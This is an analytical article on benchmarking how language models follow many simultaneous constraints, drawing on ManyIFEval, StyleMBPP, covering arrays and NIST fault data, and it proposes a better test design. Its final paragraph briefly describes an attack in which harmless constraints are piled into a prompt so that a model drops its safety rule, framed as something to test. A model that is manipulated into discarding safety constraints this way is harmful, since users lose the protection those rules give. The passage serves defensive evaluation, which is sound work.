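| Model | Rate alone | Prediction from rate alone | Per-constraint rate, ten instructions | Prediction from that rate | Actual joint success |
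|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 66% | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 66% | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 60% | 75% | 6% | 2% |

Predictions from the rate alone are too high for every model. Harada and colleagues made more careful predictions for six models by multiplying the separate rates for each instruction in the prompt, but these were still wrong by an average of 34 percentage points. When they used rates measured with ten instructions, the average error fell to two points. Multiplying the rates therefore works well in this test, and the earlier predictions failed because the rates fall when the prompt contains more instructions. But measuring those rates requires running the ten-instruction test, and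 a tester who has done that can count the answers that met every instruction.

The rates alone also barely distinguish the models. Five of the six models have rates between 94% and 96%, but their joint success rates with ten instructions range from 2% to 48%.

Harada and colleagues then tried a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If P is the joint success rate at load k, the curve is:

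ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · k

The constants a and b come from the data, and the regression's only input is the number of instructions in the prompt. It was fitted to some tasks and tested on others, with combinations of five instructions that had not appeared in the first group. It predicted joint success to within about 10 percentage points, with an average error of four points at five instructions and two at ten. About 500 answers were enough, from 50 tasks at each of the ten instruction counts.

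This is the best evidence that a small test can predict performance on untested combinations. It also shows what such a prediction requires, because the 500 answers include prompts with ten instructions. When Harada and colleagues left out the heavier loads, the errors grew:

| Loads used to fit the curve | Average error at ten instructions |
|---|---|
| Up to nine | 3 points |
| Up to seven | 9 points |
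| Up to five | 15 points |

An error of 15 points is large here, since the six models' actual success rates at ten instructions averaged only about 19%. Predicting that every model would always fail would have given an error of about 19 points. The instructions were also simple and compatible, and Harada and colleagues leave open whether the same curve would fit conditional rules or multi-step procedures.

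### How one pair can reverse a ranking

In StyleMBPP, the second test by Harada and colleagues, models write short Python programs that must follow up to six style instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than GPT-4o with one instruction and far worse with six.

| Instructions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, joint success | 96% | 84% | 67% | 48% | 29% | 1% |
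| GPT-4o, joint success | 93% | 86% | 76% | 72% | 68% | 68% |
| Possible sets that leave out a given pair | 100% | 93% | 80% | 60% | 33% | 0% |

Most of Claude's fall came from one instruction, a limit of 79 characters per line. Claude met this limit 97% of the time when it was the only instruction, but 2% of the time when the other five were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%.

A single conflicting pair could produce this pattern. Any given pair of the six instructions appears in only one of the 15 possible sets of two, but always appears in the set of six. If Claude failed whenever the pair was present, its joint success rate could not exceed the values in the last row of the table, apart from sampling error, and its scores are close to those values.

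The other instruction in the pair may be to include the MIT licence, a standard legal notice. In a common layout of the licence, the longest line has 78 characters, and turning it into a Python comment adds two more, for a total of 80. Harada and colleagues do not identify the cause, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, the models could have met both instructions by breaking that longest line earlier.

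A test of single instructions cannot detect such a pair. In a test with up to three instructions, only a fifth of the three-instruction sets would contain it, which helps explain why the regression did so badly when fitted to those results. Its average error at six instructions was 14 points, about the same as the error from predicting that every model would always fail.

IFEval scores were also a poor guide to how models performed on programs with six style instructions. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B all scored between 84% and 86% on IFEval, but 1%, 68% and 11% respectively on those programs.

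The ranking of newer models can also change as constraints are added. In Vasileva's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second of fifteen models at meeting a single constraint, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked sixth. With eight constraints, Flash-Lite met 54% of them and Pro met 30%. Pro often failed to mark its final answer, which may explain some of this reversal.

A low score on simple cases predicts performance on complex ones better than a high score does. Gemma 2 2B followed single instructions in ManyIFEval 80% of the time, but its success rate at following eight at once rounded to zero. A buyer could reasonably have rejected it for complex work on the first result alone. There are exceptions, such as Claude 4.7 Opus, which met 79% of Vasileva's constraints when given one at a time and 85% when given three together.

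### Scores that hide the fall

Even a test with many constraints can understate the drop in reliability if it reports only the success rate per constraint. When the number of instructions in ManyIFEval rose from one to ten, GPT-4o's success rate on individual instructions fell by nine points, while the rate at which it followed all of them fell by 73 points.

Averaging over several loads can also change which model appears better. Across Vasileva's test, Llama 3.1 405B met 46% of the constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42%, but Gemini met every constraint in 39% of its answers and Llama in 12%. As in AGENTIF, the per-constraint average gives more weight to prompts with many constraints, which favours Llama because it did better on prompts with six or more. Gemini's lead at light loads counts for more in the average share of answers that meet every constraint. Reporting each load separately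 avoids this problem.

Partial credit for near misses hides still more, as in the 50-point gap that Vasileva found for the ban on repeated words.

Model judges can raise scores in a similar way. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers that a verifier had also checked:

| Instructions | Joint success, verifier | Joint success, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

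The verifier's scores match GPT-4o's results in the main test, so GPT-4o was apparently judging its own answers. Adding five instructions lowered the verifier's scores by 36 points but the judge's scores by only 16.

The inflation grows partly because there are more bad answers for the judge to pass. At both loads, the judge must have passed at least 56% of the answers that the verifier failed. The judge also seems to have become worse at detecting individual mistakes at the heavier load. Failed answers contained about 1.3 mistakes on average with five instructions and 1.9 with ten, so a judge that detected individual mistakes equally well at both loads should have passed a smaller share of the failed answers with ten.

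### Choosing which combinations to test

A tester who accepts that combinations matter soon faces too many of them. Fifteen conditions that can each be on or off make 2¹⁵, or 32,768, cases. Software engineers reduce this number with a covering array, a set of tests that includes every possible setting of any two conditions. Here is one for three instructions:

| Prompt | Include a title | Use bullet points | Avoid commas |
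|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

Four prompts can test three instructions in pairs. For any two of the instructions, one prompt includes both, one includes neither, and the other two each include a different one. Testing every combination of all three would take eight prompts.

The saving grows quickly, and seven prompts are enough for fifteen conditions. The first prompt leaves every condition off. Each condition is then on in four of the other six prompts, and there are exactly 15 ways to choose four prompts from six, so every condition can have a different set of four. Any two of these sets share at least two prompts, because they have eight places between them and only six prompts to fill. Each set also contains a prompt that the other lacks. SageMath's *Covering arrays* (2022), the documentation for a mathematics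 program, gives the general rule:

number of on-or-off conditions that N tests can cover in pairs = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six tests cover ten conditions, seven cover 15 and eight cover 35. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) notes that mathematicians know the minimum number of tests for all pairs of on-or-off conditions, but that finding the smallest array is unsolved in general.

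These seven prompts would still be a poor test of a language model. The first has no conditions and each of the others has ten, so the results cannot show how reliability changes in between. If the model fails a prompt with ten conditions, the tester also cannot tell whether a particular pair caused the failure or whether ten conditions were too many. No prompt includes all three conditions from 15 of the 455 possible groups of three, so the test could miss a failure that only one of those combinations causes.

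Some instructions should never be paired. Anand and Chattaraj's 22 instructions include 15 impossible pairs, and an ordinary covering array would include all of them. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) deals with arrays that must avoid forbidden combinations.

### Do language models fail like other software?

Covering arrays work well if most failures depend on only a few conditions. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reviewed failures in several kinds of software. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault required four conditions. For a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures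 needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It concludes that testing all combinations of four to six conditions can provide very strong assurance without covering every possible case. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page of background papers, reports that nobody has since found a failure that required more than six conditions.

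The evidence has limits even for ordinary software. Another 233 device recalls lacked enough detail to count the conditions. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80% of the faults in the planning itself but only about half of those in two other parts of the program. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when behaviour depends on a sequence of events, as it does in conversations and agents' tasks.

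The rule partly fits language models. The conflicts that Anand and Chattaraj found show that pairs of constraints matter. But if load alone makes a model slightly less reliable on every constraint each time another is added, the failure at ten constraints may depend on all ten rather than on a small group. *TestifAI* (2026), which proposes another way to test combinations, also points out that covering arrays focus on coverage and do not model how interactions affect a system's behaviour.

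*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, although it combines disturbances rather than constraints. Wan and Wang asked four models 1,500 questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording of each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. They applied each change at four strengths, which produced 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two for each question.

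For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests failed at least one test that combined changes. In one case, the model correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred and when the question had a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made together. The average score would hide this problem, because fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance explains little of the result.

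They then compared ways to choose 25 of the 400 combinations for each question:

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| A covering array for pairs of settings | 53–57% |
| The strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had often caused failures in other models | About 80% |

The covering array treats the type and strength of the two changes as four separate conditions. It includes every pair of settings but only one in sixteen of the full combinations, so it can miss a failure that requires both blur and misspelling, each at a particular strength. Testing the strongest changes first was also insufficient, because between 11% and 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed at a weaker one.

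A conventional program that fails when the altitude is zero and the volume is low will usually fail whenever both are true. The same blur and misspelling, however, may mislead a language model on one question but not on the next. A pair of constraints that works in one prompt therefore needs testing in many others. The models in this study were fairly small, with at most eight billion parameters, and stronger ones might have fewer such failures.

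### A test that can support the prediction

The main requirement is to include the loads that matter and to change as little else as possible between them. A workable design has six parts:

1. **Build the heavy cases first.** For each of 100 tasks, choose twelve compatible constraints, then remove some at random to make versions with eight, four, two and one. Each constraint then has the same chance of appearing at every load as any other in its set, so the heavier prompts do not contain easier or harder constraints on average. Screening each set separately would change the mix, as it did in Vasileva's test.
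2. **Vary length separately.** Prompts with more constraints are usually longer. Kutomanov avoids confusing the two effects by changing the number of rules and the length of the text independently. In ordinary prompts, a tester can run every load at both a short and a long length. Simply padding the lighter prompts is riskier, because extra text alone lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in Anand and Chattaraj's experiment.
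3. **Give every model enough room to answer.** The output allowance should be the same at every load and large enough that almost no answer is cut off. The tester should report any that are.
4. **Count complete successes at each load.** A verifier should check every constraint it can. If a model judge checks the rest, people should first test it on answers with many constraints and only one or two mistakes.
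5. **Correct for guessing at each load.** If a case consists of yes-or-no decisions, someone who guesses gets one decision right half the time but gets five right only 3% of the time. The raw score would fall by 47 points even though the guesser knew equally little in both cases.
6. **Weight the results by the real mix of cases.** The tester can count how many constraints apply in a sample of real requests and use those shares in the formula for the overall rate.

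Suppose that 30% of a company's requests have two constraints, 50% have five and 20% have ten. Based on their ManyIFEval scores, GPT-4o would complete about 58% of these requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 73%. With a single instruction, the two models scored 94% and 95%.

The test should match real prompts in the kinds of constraints it uses as well as their number. The agent instructions that Qi and colleagues collected average about twelve constraints, but a test with twelve random word bans would be little help in predicting how such agents perform. It is better to take whole sets of constraints from real prompts, because rules that often appear together can conflict, as a JSON rule does with rules about headings, and a random draw might rarely include those conflicts. Sets that turn out to be impossible belong in a separate part of the report, because the company needs to know about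 them but no model could have passed them.

With 100 answers at each constraint load, a joint success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. That sample is large enough to detect a steep fall but too small to certify a very reliable system, because even a model that passed all 100 could have a true rate as low as 97%. A separate set of prompts should cover the most common pairs of constraints, with several tasks for each pair, since one success does not show that a model handles that pair reliably.

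Some researchers apply similar ideas to safety tests. *STELLAR* (2026), which searches for failures in applications built on language models, compares its search with a method that samples combinations of four features, because covering every combination would be infeasible. Vasileva warns that an attacker could add many harmless constraints to a prompt so that the model drops a safety constraint, but did not test this. The design above could test it if every prompt contained the same safety rule and researchers reported the success rate for that rule separately at each load.
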